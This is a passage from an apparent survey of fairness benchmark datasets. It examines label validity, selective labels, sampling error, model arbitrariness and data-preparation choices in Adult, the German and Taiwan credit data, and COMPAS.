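| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to construct it? | Unknown, since Adult has no later information about anyone |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | Partly, since income rises with education |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Employers who relied on it could carry past pay differences into hiring |

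The $50,000 cut-off has a problem with content validity. A surgeon who works one day a week may fall below it, while a clerk who sold some shares may be above it.

Discriminant validity matters more for fairness, because pay may reflect discrimination. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in US health care, where hospitals used predicted costs to decide which patients needed extra help. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Costs depended on how the health system had treated people as well as on how ill they were, just as incomes depend on how employers have treated people.

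An invented example shows how unequal pay can affect a fairness metric. Among 100 men and 100 women, 30 of each are qualified, and all 60 would earn more than $50,000 if pay were equal. But employers pay women 15% less, so the 12 qualified women who would have earned between $50,000 and about $58,800 earn less than $50,000. The dataset labels 30 men and 18 women as high earners. A classifier that predicts every label correctly satisfies equalized odds, even though it selects all the qualified men and only 60% of the qualified women.

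Adult has no column for qualifications in this sense, so nobody can measure the 40-point difference. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined the datasets in Le Quy and colleagues' survey for problems like this one, but left out Adult. They call its task "synthetic" because whether a label is biased depends on the decision it informs, and Adult doesn't specify a decision.

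### Default as a measure of credit risk

Whether a customer will default next month is much closer to something a lender wants to know. Researchers disagree about whether default is a proxy. Fawkes and colleagues do not list a proxy problem for either credit dataset, but *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) treats default as an observable stand-in for creditworthiness.

Whether a label is suitable depends on what the lender wants to decide. The Taiwan label suits a bank that wants to forecast next month's missed payments. A bank deciding whether to keep a customer for ten years needs a broader measure than whether the customer missed a payment in one month during a debt crisis. German Credit's label covers the whole loan, but it treats a single late payment and a complete default as the same outcome.

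Banks also influence the outcomes they record. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a bank that approves loans with a fair model but sets interest rates with an older formula. Higher rates make a loan harder to repay, so an unfair formula could make one group look riskier. They see the same problem in both credit datasets, because the lender sets the credit limit and the limit affects the chance of default.

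Collection practices can have the same effect. Suppose men and women both have a 26% chance of defaulting without a reminder call and a 20% chance with one. If the bank calls every woman and a third of the men, it will record default rates of 20% for women and 24% for men. These are close to the rates in the Taiwan data. Researchers cannot rule this explanation out, because the dataset has no columns for interest rates, reminders or debt collection.

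Fawkes and colleagues define versions of the fairness metrics that use the outcome each person would have had under the same policy. In the example, sending everyone a reminder would make both default rates 20%. To calculate this, the bank would need to know how reminders affect default, which it could find out with an experiment.

### What fairness metrics assume about the label

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space from the observed space. The construct space describes people as they really are in the respects that matter for a decision, such as how well they know a job. The observed space contains what someone has recorded about them, such as their years of experience. An algorithm can only use the observed space, so any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about how the two are related. Friedler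 and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": people who are similar in the records are similar in reality, and people who differ in the records really differ.
- "We're all equal": the groups are about the same in reality, so a difference between them in the records comes from how someone measured them. Some people instead hold that the groups differ through no fault of their own and that decisions should treat them as equal.

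They also define structural bias, which occurs when measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them:

group skew = distortion between groups / distortion within groups

Unclear exam questions might make everyone's score somewhat inaccurate. Deducting ten points from every member of one group creates a large skew against that group, even though the ranking within it stays the same.

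Friedler and colleagues proved that treating people with similar records similarly gives fair decisions if the records are accurate, and that giving groups the same distribution of decisions avoids discrimination if the groups are equal. But if the groups really differ, the second method puts the better-performing group at a disadvantage.

In the pay example, the classifier rejects 12 qualified women but satisfies equalized odds, because that criterion treats the recorded labels as correct. The classifier violates demographic parity, because it selects 30% of the men and 18% of the women, but it would also do so if only 18 women were qualified. Both possibilities fit the recorded labels, and collecting more records of the same kind would not show which is true. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about medical labels, and recommends comparing them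 with other measures of health or running a dedicated experiment.

### The argument about COMPAS

Bao, Zhou and colleagues show in *It's COMPASlicated* how these problems affect criminal justice data. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the COMPAS dataset only records whether police arrested the person again. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so two people who commit the same offence can have different chances of arrest. A model with equal error rates for predicting arrests may therefore have unequal error rates for predicting crimes. Fabris and colleagues conclude more generally that when data are biased, an algorithm's true fairness may differ a lot from its reported fairness.

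Courts also use missed hearings as a sign that a defendant might flee. Many people miss hearings because of work or transport problems, which are related to race and class. The COMPAS dataset also has a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off only to people who had not reoffended, which made the reoffending rate too high.

The argument about arrests applies better to Adult than to the credit data. Employers help determine who has a high income, just as police help determine who has an arrest record. But a bank knows about every payment its customers miss, so no group's defaults are more likely to go undetected.

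Bao and colleagues also argue that a fair model does not guarantee fair decisions. Judges can ignore its recommendations, and some studies suggest that they deviate from them more often for Black defendants. This is a serious problem in hiring if a recruiter can choose anyone from the model's shortlist, but less of a problem for a bank that sets credit limits automatically.

### How much label error it takes

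Fawkes and colleagues developed a way to calculate how far a fairness result could be wrong. A researcher draws a diagram of how the recorded data might differ from the data they want, then sets a limit on that difference, for example that at most 5% of labels are wrong. Software then searches for the smallest and largest fairness gaps consistent with the records and the limit. It needs only each person's group, label and prediction.

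One study trained a classifier on Adult to satisfy equalized odds, then calculated how large the gap could be if up to 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing. It could reach the metric's maximum value, partly because the cleaned data has only 1,669 high-earning women. They make up 3.7% of all rows, so if 5% of labels are wrong, the errors could include all of these women's labels.

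Fawkes and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, and real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated. They also tested three types of classifier on 14 datasets and found that demographic parity was the least sensitive metric and comparisons of precision were the most sensitive. Demographic parity is less sensitive partly because it ignores the label, which is an advantage only when the label is untrustworthy.

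Some label errors don't affect some metrics. Suppose a classifier identifies 20 of the 30 qualified women in the pay example, and 12 of the 30, at random, lose the high-income label because they are underpaid. On average, the classifier will have identified 12 of the 18 who keep the label. The true positive rate is two thirds either way, so the equal opportunity gap is still correct even though 40% of the women's positive labels are missing.

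Fawkes and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the errors go in only one direction and, among people with the same group and true outcome, are unrelated to the predictions. The second condition is unlikely to hold in Adult, because underpayment probably varies with occupation, hours and marital status, which classifiers use to make their predictions.

### The applicants who are missing

However accurate the labels are, they are missing for people whose outcomes were never observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Likewise, a bank finds out whether someone will repay a loan only if it makes the loan.

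Rejected applicants, whose outcomes are missing, can far outnumber the borrowers whose outcomes are recorded. *Hidden Tails* (2026) covers 390,644 applications that the online lender LendingClub received in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 86% of applications. It published some information about the people it rejected, but the Taiwan and German datasets contain none, not even the number of rejections.

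This makes it impossible to explain why women in the Taiwan data defaulted less often than men. In an invented example, the bank can accurately estimate each applicant's risk of default, and women either have a lower risk or face a stricter standard.

| | Men | Women, if they have a lower risk | Women, if they face a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an 18% risk | 500 | 500 | 500 |
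| Applicants with a 24% risk | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants with a 30% risk | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Highest risk the bank accepts | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| Customers in the dataset | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaults | 360 (24%) | 210 (21%) | 210 (21%) |
| Share of reliable applicants approved | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The two columns for women describe the same 1,000 customers and differ only in how many of the 500 women the bank rejected would have repaid. Those 500 women are not in the dataset. Under the stricter standard, 350 of them would have repaid, and the bank's decisions have an equal opportunity gap of 31 percentage points. If women instead have a lower risk, the gap is zero. A researcher with only the customer records would get identical results in both cases, however many variables the records included.

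The explanation also affects what a fairness intervention should do. A model trained on these customers will predict fewer defaults among women, and a method that enforces demographic parity will reduce this advantage. If the bank had held women to a stricter standard, the method would disadvantage them because of that earlier unfair treatment.

### The outcome test

Economists have long tried to detect discrimination in lending from records like these. The most direct approach, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), is to compare approval rates for applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and savings. But the lender may have relied on information that the researcher lacks. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares the results of the decisions instead. If women who get loans repay more often than men who get loans, the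 lender may have approved women only if they were exceptionally safe borrowers.

On the Taiwan data, the outcome test would suggest that the bank discriminated against women, because they defaulted less often than men. In the invented example, that conclusion is correct if the bank held women to a stricter standard, but wrong if the women who applied had a lower risk of default. In the second case, the bank accepts anyone with a risk of up to 30%, and women default less only because no women near that limit applied.

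The outcome test goes wrong because discrimination affects people close to the limit, while a default rate is an average over all customers, including very safe ones. This is the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a test that jointly estimates each group's risks and the standard applied to that group. They used it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading. Their data included people whom police had stopped but not searched. The equivalent group in lending is rejected applicants, whom the Taiwan dataset leaves out, so it cannot support a similar analysis.

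### Fairness adjustments that use only approved customers

A fairness intervention can also fail unnoticed because applicants are missing from the data. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied what happens when a model adjusted to be fair to past customers is used on all applicants.

Suppose the bank in the example becomes more cautious and accepts only men with a risk of 24% or less, which means approving 69% of reliable men. An equal opportunity method then looks for a rule that approves 69% of the reliable women among past customers. One such rule accepts every woman with an 18% risk and a random 36% of those with a 24% risk.

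The measured gap is now zero. This is correct if the past customers include all the women who applied. But if the bank had rejected 500 women with a 30% risk, the new rule approves only 48% of all reliable women, and the real gap is 21 points. Kallus and Zhou showed that after such an adjustment,

real gap = Δ_men − Δ_women

where Δ is the true positive rate among all applicants minus the rate among past customers. Here Δ is 0 for men and −21 points for women.

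The group that was screened more strictly in the past is disadvantaged again, which Kallus and Zhou call "bias in, bias out". They found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants. Using New York police data, they adjusted a model so that, among people police had stopped, it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that across the city's whole population, the model would wrongly target 11% of white people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

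Missing people do not always cause this problem. If a bank had rejected a third of women at random, the remaining women would have the same mix of risks as the full group, and the adjustment would work. The direction of the error also depends on who is missing. When Kallus and Zhou removed the customers with the lowest incomes from a set of credit card records, the adjusted model put younger people at a disadvantage. When they removed those with the lowest income per dependent, it put older people at a disadvantage instead. To predict the direction for the Taiwan data, a researcher would need to know how the bank chose its customers, which Yeh and Lien do not explain.

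*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that other studies have found that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for the whole applicant pool. The applicant pool may itself be selective. Fawkes and colleagues point out that women may not apply to a firm with a reputation for rejecting them, so the firm's decisions could look fair among the women who do apply.

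### Estimating what is missing

Sensitivity analysis can give useful limits if researchers know roughly how large the problem is. Suppose the bank in the example reveals that it rejected only 100 women. Even if all 100 would have repaid, the bank approved 790 of 890 reliable women, so the equal opportunity gap is at most 11 points. Researchers can't set this limit without the number of rejections. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions create false confidence, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

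Lenders often use reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved based on the behaviour of approved ones. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, used a model trained on approved applicants to score 264 rejected ones. It concluded that the results strengthened confidence in extending the model to new applicants. But nobody knows whether the 264 would have repaid, so the scores cannot confirm the model's predictions about them.

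A more careful approach gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. If the bank approved one in four people with a certain profile, each approved person with that profile counts as four. Kallus and Zhou proved that this gives correct error rates if the bank's decisions depended only on recorded information, apart from chance. The method also requires the full applications of rejected people, and at least some approvals for every kind of applicant. In the example with a stricter standard, it can't account for rejected women with a 30% risk because the bank approved no women at that risk.

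These conditions are hard to meet in practice. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that in 2004 Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference and found that it held only under narrow conditions. Even LendingClub's records of rejected applications and issued loans are not fully comparable. *Hidden Tails* notes that the recorded amount for a rejected application is what the person asked for, while the credit department may have reduced the amount for an issued loan.

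*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming they are probably right. In lending, this would mean assuming that an applicant whom every loan officer would reject would have defaulted. That is reasonable if the officers share real expertise, but any prejudice they share would be built into the labels.

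Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing an outcome they can observe for everyone. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* used bank account ownership instead of default in its African data. This label is available for survey respondents whether or not anyone has lent them money. But owning an account also depends on whether there is a branch nearby, so this solution to selective labels creates a problem of construct validity.

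*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender needs only its approval rates to measure demographic parity. The Taiwan and German datasets include only people who were approved, so their users cannot calculate even these rates.

### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can replace these assumptions with evidence by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. In the example with a stricter standard, the bank could give cards to 50 of the 500 rejected women, chosen at random. If about 15 defaulted, as expected, the bank would estimate the group's default rate at 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That would be enough to show that most of the rejected women would not default.

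Random approvals solve the problem of selective labels for the applicants they cover, but they cost the lender money and may leave some people with debts they cannot repay. The difficulty is greater in criminal justice, where courts cannot release dangerous defendants just to collect data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes how high stakes make careful testing both more important and more difficult.

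Random approvals do not show whether default is the right outcome to measure, or whether the lender's interest rates and reminders contributed to it. Researchers also cannot add them to old data, because the Taiwanese bank would have had to approve the extra applicants before 2005.

### Comparing methods without a valid label

Many researchers would reply that they use these datasets only to compare methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' criticism of COMPAS but still uses the dataset "only as a technical comparison" with earlier results. This is a good defence when the claim is only about how the methods perform on that label.

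The defence is weaker if the researcher recommends the winning method for real decisions, because a biased label can reverse the ranking of methods. The pay example below shows this by comparing a classifier that reproduces the income labels with one that selects everyone who is qualified.

| | Reproduces the labels | Selects the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 30 men, 18 women | 30 men, 30 women |
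| Accuracy, by income label | 100% | 94% |
| False positive rate gap, by income label | 0 | 15 points |
| Accuracy, by qualification | 94% | 100% |
| True positive rate gap, by qualification | 40 points | 0 |

A benchmark that used the income label would rank the first classifier higher on both accuracy and equalized odds, even though the second makes no mistakes about who is qualified. Bao and colleagues cite research on a related danger. When label errors differ between groups, enforcing fairness on the recorded labels can make a model both less accurate and less fair when measured against the true labels.

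They suggest that reviewers ask for well-designed simulations instead of irrelevant experiments on COMPAS. In a simulation, the researcher creates the true outcomes, adds errors to the labels and removes some people from the data, and can then check each method against the true outcomes. The results still depend on whether the simulated errors resemble real ones, but at least the researcher has to state them.

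## How much of a measured gap is noise or data processing

Even if every label is correct, a measured fairness gap depends partly on chance and partly on the researcher's choices. A random split determines who is in the test set, training on slightly different people produces a different model, and data cleaning changes the records. Researchers can measure each effect separately by varying it while holding the other two fixed.

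### Who lands in the test set

Suppose a researcher puts 30% of German Credit in the test set and compares customers aged 25 or under with older ones. The test set will have about 33 creditworthy younger customers and 177 creditworthy older ones. If the model correctly approves 85% of both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the equal opportunity gap extends this far on either side:

1.96 · √(0.85 · 0.15 · (1/33 + 1/177)) ≈ 0.13

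A model that treats the two groups equally could therefore easily have a measured gap of 10 points in either direction. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 33 younger customers, each of whom changes the group's rate by three points. Reducing the margin to five points would take a test set of about 2,100 people, more than twice the size of the whole dataset.

The table applies the same formula to other comparisons, again with a 30% test set and a true positive rate of 0.85.

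| Comparison | People with the positive label in the test set | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 25 or under and older | 33 and 177 | 13 points |
| Credit Card Default, men and women (positive label: default) | 862 and 1,129 | 3 points |
| Adult, women and men | 501 and 2,862 | 3 points |
| Adult, Black women and white men | 38 and 2,626 | 11 points |
| Adult, Asian-Pac-Islander women and white men | 20 and 2,626 | 16 points |

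Adult is 45 times as large as German Credit after cleaning, but comparing Black women with white men in Adult is almost as imprecise as comparing younger with older customers in German Credit. The demographic parity gap between men and women in Adult uses everyone in the test set and has a margin of error of only about one point, so chance cannot explain a gap of 18 points.

Many papers average their results over several random splits to reduce the effect of any one split. This is sensible, because a 2019 comparison of fairness interventions by Friedler, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and three co-authors found that the results were sensitive to how the data were split. But every split of German Credit draws on the same 1,000 customers, so averaging over even a hundred splits cannot show how the results would have differed with another 1,000 customers from the same bank.

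Two methods are easier to compare than two groups, because both methods can make predictions for the same test set. Suppose an intervention approves three more of the 33 creditworthy younger customers and changes nothing else. The gap shrinks by nine points, with a margin of error of about ten. That margin is narrower than the one for the gap itself, but the range still includes zero. If each change were equally likely to help or harm a younger customer, all three would go in the same direction one time in four.

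### Testing groups of different sizes

In many audits, a model counts as unfair if its gap exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 10 points, regardless of sampling error. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to 20% of people. If only one person in a group of 20 gets a positive prediction, the gap is 15 points and the model fails the audit. But a random group of 20 people would have at most one positive prediction about 7% of the time. If 18% of a group of 5,000 people get positive predictions, the gap is only two points and the model passes, even though a gap that large would rarely occur by chance in a group of that size.

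*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* replaces the threshold with a statistical test of whether a group's rate of positive predictions differs from everyone else's. The type of test depends on the size of the group:

- If there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions both inside and outside the group, the method uses a standard formula for the confidence interval, similar to the one above.
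- Otherwise, it simulates many sets of rates that are plausible given the counts, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

In both cases, the test finds a violation only if the interval excludes zero. The method's developers compared the test with a 10-point threshold on Adult, using 20 random splits that each held out a third of the data for testing. For one small group, the threshold indicated a violation but the test did not. The test did find a violation for a much larger group, although the gap was under 10 points. For a third group, both results changed with the split, so the test reduces the problem but does not remove it.

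The evidence needed also depends on how common negative predictions are. If a model rejects 30% of all people, rejecting six members of a group of ten is enough for the test to find a disadvantage. If it rejects half of all people, the model has to reject nine of the ten. A result of "no violation" is not evidence that the model is fair to groups too small to test, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* places in a "no-power zone".

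Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. The study's five race categories, four age bands and two sexes form 40 combinations. If none of these groups were disadvantaged, 40 tests at the 5% level could still produce two false alarms on average.

The difference between the highest and lowest group rates tends to grow with the number of groups, even without any real disparity. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, reports this problem in its own pilot, which compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same test and treated a ratio of 2.4 as evidence of disparity. The expected ratio with no disparity is about 2.25.

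Adult has ten combinations of race and sex, and for ten groups the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.7. If each group's measured true positive rate had a standard error of five points, the highest and lowest rates would differ by about 15 points on average even if the underlying rates were equal. Some of the difference between the highest and lowest rates that Kokhlikyan and colleagues report on Adult may therefore be noise.

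### What training happens to produce

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) took 101 bootstrap samples from the same training set. For each sample, they drew people at random and put each one back before the next draw, so some people appeared several times and others not at all. They trained a model on each sample and used every model to classify the same test set. They repeated this procedure for ten random train/test splits on the smaller datasets and five on the larger ones.

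If the 101 models disagree about someone, that person's result depends on which model the researcher happened to train. Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, chosen at random, give the person the same prediction:

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict the negative label and B₁ the positive one. Self-consistency is 1 if all 101 models agree and 0.495 if they split 50 to 51, in which case the prediction is effectively random.

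Self-consistency measures how arbitrary a prediction is, not whether it is correct, because it doesn't depend on the true label. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, most people in Adult had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were more arbitrary than those for women. On COMPAS, almost a quarter of defendants had a self-consistency close to 0.5.

To reduce arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues used simple ensembling, which takes a majority vote of the models and withholds a prediction when self-consistency is below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for a prediction to be made. In a second version, super ensembling, each of the 101 votes is the majority vote of a group of models, which makes the votes more consistent.

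The table gives the share of people who received no prediction under simple ensembling. The mortgage data come from 2017 applications in New York State.

| Dataset | Group | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women | 1.8% | 18.2% | 11.2% |
| Adult | Men | 4.4% | 37.7% | 28.4% |
| Credit Card Default | Women | 2.1% | 56.7% | 24.0% |
| Credit Card Default | Men | 2.5% | 59.9% | 28.1% |
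| New York mortgages | Non-white applicants | 2.0% | 47.1% | 35.6% |
| New York mortgages | White applicants | 1.9% | 40.9% | 29.3% |

The type of model matters more here than the size of the dataset. The mortgage data have 244,107 rows, eight times as many as the Taiwan data, but random forests still gave conflicting predictions for roughly a third of the applicants. Logistic regression was far more stable on all three datasets.

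German Credit was unstable even with logistic regression, which gave no prediction for about 21% of each sex. Cooper and colleagues removed the customers whose sex is unclear, which left 690 people, only 92 of them women. They then trained 1,001 random forests on each of 1,000 splits. The average error rate was 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men, but the women's rate had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across splits. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the dataset is too small to support reliable general claims.

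### Whether the models were close to fair

Cooper and colleagues claim that most of the standard tasks are close to fair before any intervention. Individual models could favour either group, but these differences mostly cancelled out in the average over many models. On the Taiwan data, they report that single random forests had gaps between the sexes of 1.7 percentage points in the false negative rate and 1.0 point in the false positive rate.

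They name Adult as one of two exceptions. Its reported false negative gap by sex was 6.3 points for single random forests, 4.1 after simple ensembling and 5.8 after super ensembling. The other seems to be the task of predicting employment from California census data.

They also released software for a much larger collection, over 140 million US mortgage records from 2007 to 2017 published under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They tested the 2017 data from New York and Texas (576,978 rows for Texas) and again reported mostly small gaps. They meant this to address the concern that the earlier results came from small datasets.

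The false negative rates in Cooper and colleagues' tables don't match their definition. They define the rate in the usual way, as the share of people with the positive label whom the model misses. But in the tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate. Unless a model is perfect, this can happen only if both rates are shares of everyone in the group.

The usual rates can be calculated from the same tables. The share of a group with the positive label equals the share predicted positive, minus the share that are false positives, plus the share that are false negatives. For women in Adult, single random forests give 9.8% − 3.7% + 5.3% = 11.4%, which matches the share of high earners among women in the cleaned data. The high earners whom the forests miss make up 5.3% of all women, so the forests miss 5.3/11.4 = 46% of high-earning women.

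| Task and model | Type of error | Reported rates | Rates among people with the relevant label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, single random forests | High earners missed | Women 5.3%, men 11.6% | Women 46%, men 37% |
| Adult, simple ensembling of forests | High earners missed | Women 3.5%, men 7.6% | Women 46%, men 29% |
| Credit Card Default, single random forests | Defaulters missed | Women 13.3%, men 15.0% | Women 63%, men 62% |
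| New York mortgages, single logistic regressions | Rejected applicants predicted to be approved | Hispanic 10.7%, non-Hispanic 11.5% | Hispanic 37%, non-Hispanic 51% |
| COMPAS, single random forests | Non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend | Non-white 18.0%, white 16.0% | Non-white 35%, white 26% |

On Adult, the correction reverses the direction of the gap. Based on the reported rates, the models appear to miss more men, but they are more likely to miss a high-earning woman than a high-earning man. Simple ensembling widens the gap from about 10 points to 17.

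The claim that the models are close to fair holds for the Taiwan data, where the corrected gap is about one point, and for random forests on the California version of ACSIncome, where the corrected gaps between the sexes are also about one point. It does not hold for COMPAS or for the New York mortgages by ethnicity. Averaging over many models removes noise, but a substantial gap remains on several of these datasets.

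The claim also covers only error rates, not demographic parity. On the New York mortgage data, logistic regression predicted approval for 83.2% of non-Hispanic applicants and 73.5% of Hispanic applicants, a demographic parity gap of 9.7 points. On Adult, the gap between the sexes was 20.0 points for single random forests and 17.1 points after simple ensembling.

### What abstaining leaves out

One objection to simple ensembling is that it improves the results by removing the hardest cases. On Adult, random forests had an error rate of about 17% with no abstention. With abstention, the error rate was about 8% among people who still received a prediction and close to 40% among those who did not.

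High earners were especially likely to be left out. Combining the abstention rates with the corrected error rates gives the following results for Adult's high earners:

| Result for high earners | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction from a single random forest | 54% | 63% |
| Correct prediction from simple ensembling | 32% | 42% |
| Wrong prediction from simple ensembling | 27% | 17% |
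| No prediction from simple ensembling | 41% | 41% |

When everyone is counted, the share of high earners whom the model correctly identifies is about 10 points lower for women than for men, both before and after ensembling. A comparison limited to people with predictions does not show this. It is also unfair to ordinary interventions, which have to classify everyone.

Abstaining can still be reasonable, since a bank might prefer to have a loan officer review an application when its models disagree. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is better than an arbitrary decision. But the fairness of the whole process then depends on the loan officers' decisions, which the experiment does not include. Super ensembling avoids much of this problem because it abstained for only 2.0% of women and 5.4% of men in Adult. Its corrected false negative gap was about 10 points, roughly the same as for single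 forests.

Neither kind of ensembling can correct unfair labels, because all 101 models learn from them. In the mortgage data, the label records whether the lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid, so a model with equal error rates could still reproduce discriminatory decisions.

### Random seeds and rounding

Many training methods involve random choices, such as the order in which they process the records, so repeated runs can produce different models even on the same data. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) reports that Ganesh and colleagues found this randomness alone caused substantial variation in fairness metrics between training runs.

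Zhang and Chu kept the trained model fixed and changed only the arithmetic that computes its predictions. Graphics chips often round numbers to save time, and different chips round differently. A score just above the cut-off can then fall just below it, which changes the person's prediction.

The study used four public tasks, including ACSIncome, with 204,204 people in the test sets in total. For a language model with four billion parameters, a common rounding setting changed 41 predictions on one chip and 39 on another, often for different people. No pass-or-fail fairness verdict changed under the tests planned in advance.

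More aggressive compression, which many companies use to run models cheaply, had larger effects. On a task that predicts employment, a larger language model selected 45% of people at full precision and 54% with 8-bit numbers. Its demographic parity gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, below the audit's limit of 5. The apparent improvement came from selecting more people. When Zhang and Chu made the compressed model select the same number of people as the original, it failed the audit again.

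Whenever a change in arithmetic or compression changed a fairness verdict, the confidence interval from sampling error already included the limit, so rounding matters little for most comparisons on these datasets. It matters mainly to the individuals whose predictions change and to audits that treat a gap of 4.9 points as fair and 5.1 points as unfair.

### How the researcher prepared the data

Applying survey weights can also change whether a model passes. In the employment audit, the larger language model at full precision failed with an unweighted equalized odds gap of 5.15 points, but the same predictions passed when Zhang and Chu applied the survey's weights.

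Researchers make many choices of this kind. For Adult, they might delete incomplete rows, treat missing values as a separate category or fill them in. They can keep or drop the survey weight as a feature, use one education column or both, use the original split or a new one, and set the cut-off at 0.5 or at a value that matches the base rate. These options make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and different ways of grouping race or age add more.

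A multiverse analysis runs every combination of design and evaluation choices and reports the full range of results. Simson and colleagues used one to study how these choices affect fairness scores. Zhang and Chu report that such choices can give the same model very different scores, which lets someone "hack" a metric by publishing only the most favourable result.

Choosing the smallest gap from several set-ups can be misleading even if the set-up has no real effect. If 48 results varied independently around the true gap with a standard deviation of two points, the smallest would be about 4.5 points too low on average. In practice the results share most of their data, so the error would usually be smaller. Choosing the set-up before seeing the results would avoid this error, though the result would still depend on the set-up.

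Missing data have received the most detailed study. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, deliberately removed a large share of values from three popular fairness datasets, which cover credit risk, criminal justice and income. They removed values in three ways:

- completely at random
- more often for disadvantaged groups
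- depending on the missing value itself, as when people with less education are less willing to report it.

They then deleted the incomplete rows or filled in the missing values with the most common value, a regression estimate or values from similar people. They trained several types of classifier and measured the gaps in demographic parity, true positive rate and false positive rate.

The reason the values were missing had no significant effect on fairness. Deleting incomplete rows gave the smallest gaps on average, and random forests had smaller gaps than the other classifiers. But the effect of each way of handling missing values often depended on the classifier, so these averages may not hold for a particular combination of method and classifier.

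A gap can shrink after deletion without anyone being treated more fairly. Bhatti and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study by Fernando and colleagues, which found the smallest demographic parity gaps among rows with missing values and concluded that those rows were fairer. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that favourable outcomes may be rarer in these rows for both groups, which leaves less room for a gap.

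The Adult records support this explanation. Among people with missing values, about 18% of men and 7% of women have high incomes, a gap of 11 points. Among people with complete records, the figures are 31% and 11%, a gap of 20 points. But the ratio of the two rates is almost the same in both sets of records, with men about 2.7 times as likely as women to have high incomes, so the incomplete records look fairer only when the gap is measured as a difference in rates.

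A bank cannot delete an applicant who leaves a field blank, so a fairness result computed after deleting incomplete rows does not show how the model would treat that person. Fernando and colleagues found that filling in missing values gave higher accuracy but larger gaps than deleting the rows. Researchers who compare the two approaches therefore need to test them on the same people, including those with incomplete records.

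## Whether comparisons of fairness methods hold on other data

Even if one intervention beats another on Adult, and neither chance nor data preparation explains the result, it is better in general only if it also wins on data that nobody has tried yet. Several groups have repeated such comparisons on dozens of other datasets, and they seem to disagree about whether any method is reliably best.

### The case for the standard datasets

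*Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* (Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages that made the standard datasets popular: they contain real records about individuals, include at least one protected attribute, have a label that is good or bad for the person, and are openly available. It adds that computer scientists work to conference deadlines and often spend little time choosing data.

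Real records matter because the relationships between their columns are hard to invent. In Adult, hours, occupation and marital status are all related to both sex and income, and an intervention has to handle these relationships together. The base rates for men and women also differ by 20 percentage points, leaving a large gap to remove.

Small tables also take little computing time. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 1,000 models on a medical survey of 49,075 people, about the size of Adult, in 31 hours of processor time. Training the same number on each of five large census tables took about 2,100 hours per table. A student with a laptop can therefore run a thorough comparison on Adult but not on its larger replacements.

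Using a standard dataset also lets researchers compare a new method with hundreds of published results. These comparisons are less useful than they seem, because differences in data preparation can change how methods rank on the same dataset.

A failure on a standard dataset can disprove a general claim even if the dataset doesn't represent anything beyond itself. Li and colleagues found that adversarial training on Adult shrank the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. This is enough to show that reducing the first gap doesn't always reduce the second. A success is much weaker evidence, because it shows that a method can work but not how often it would work on other data.

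### The census tasks

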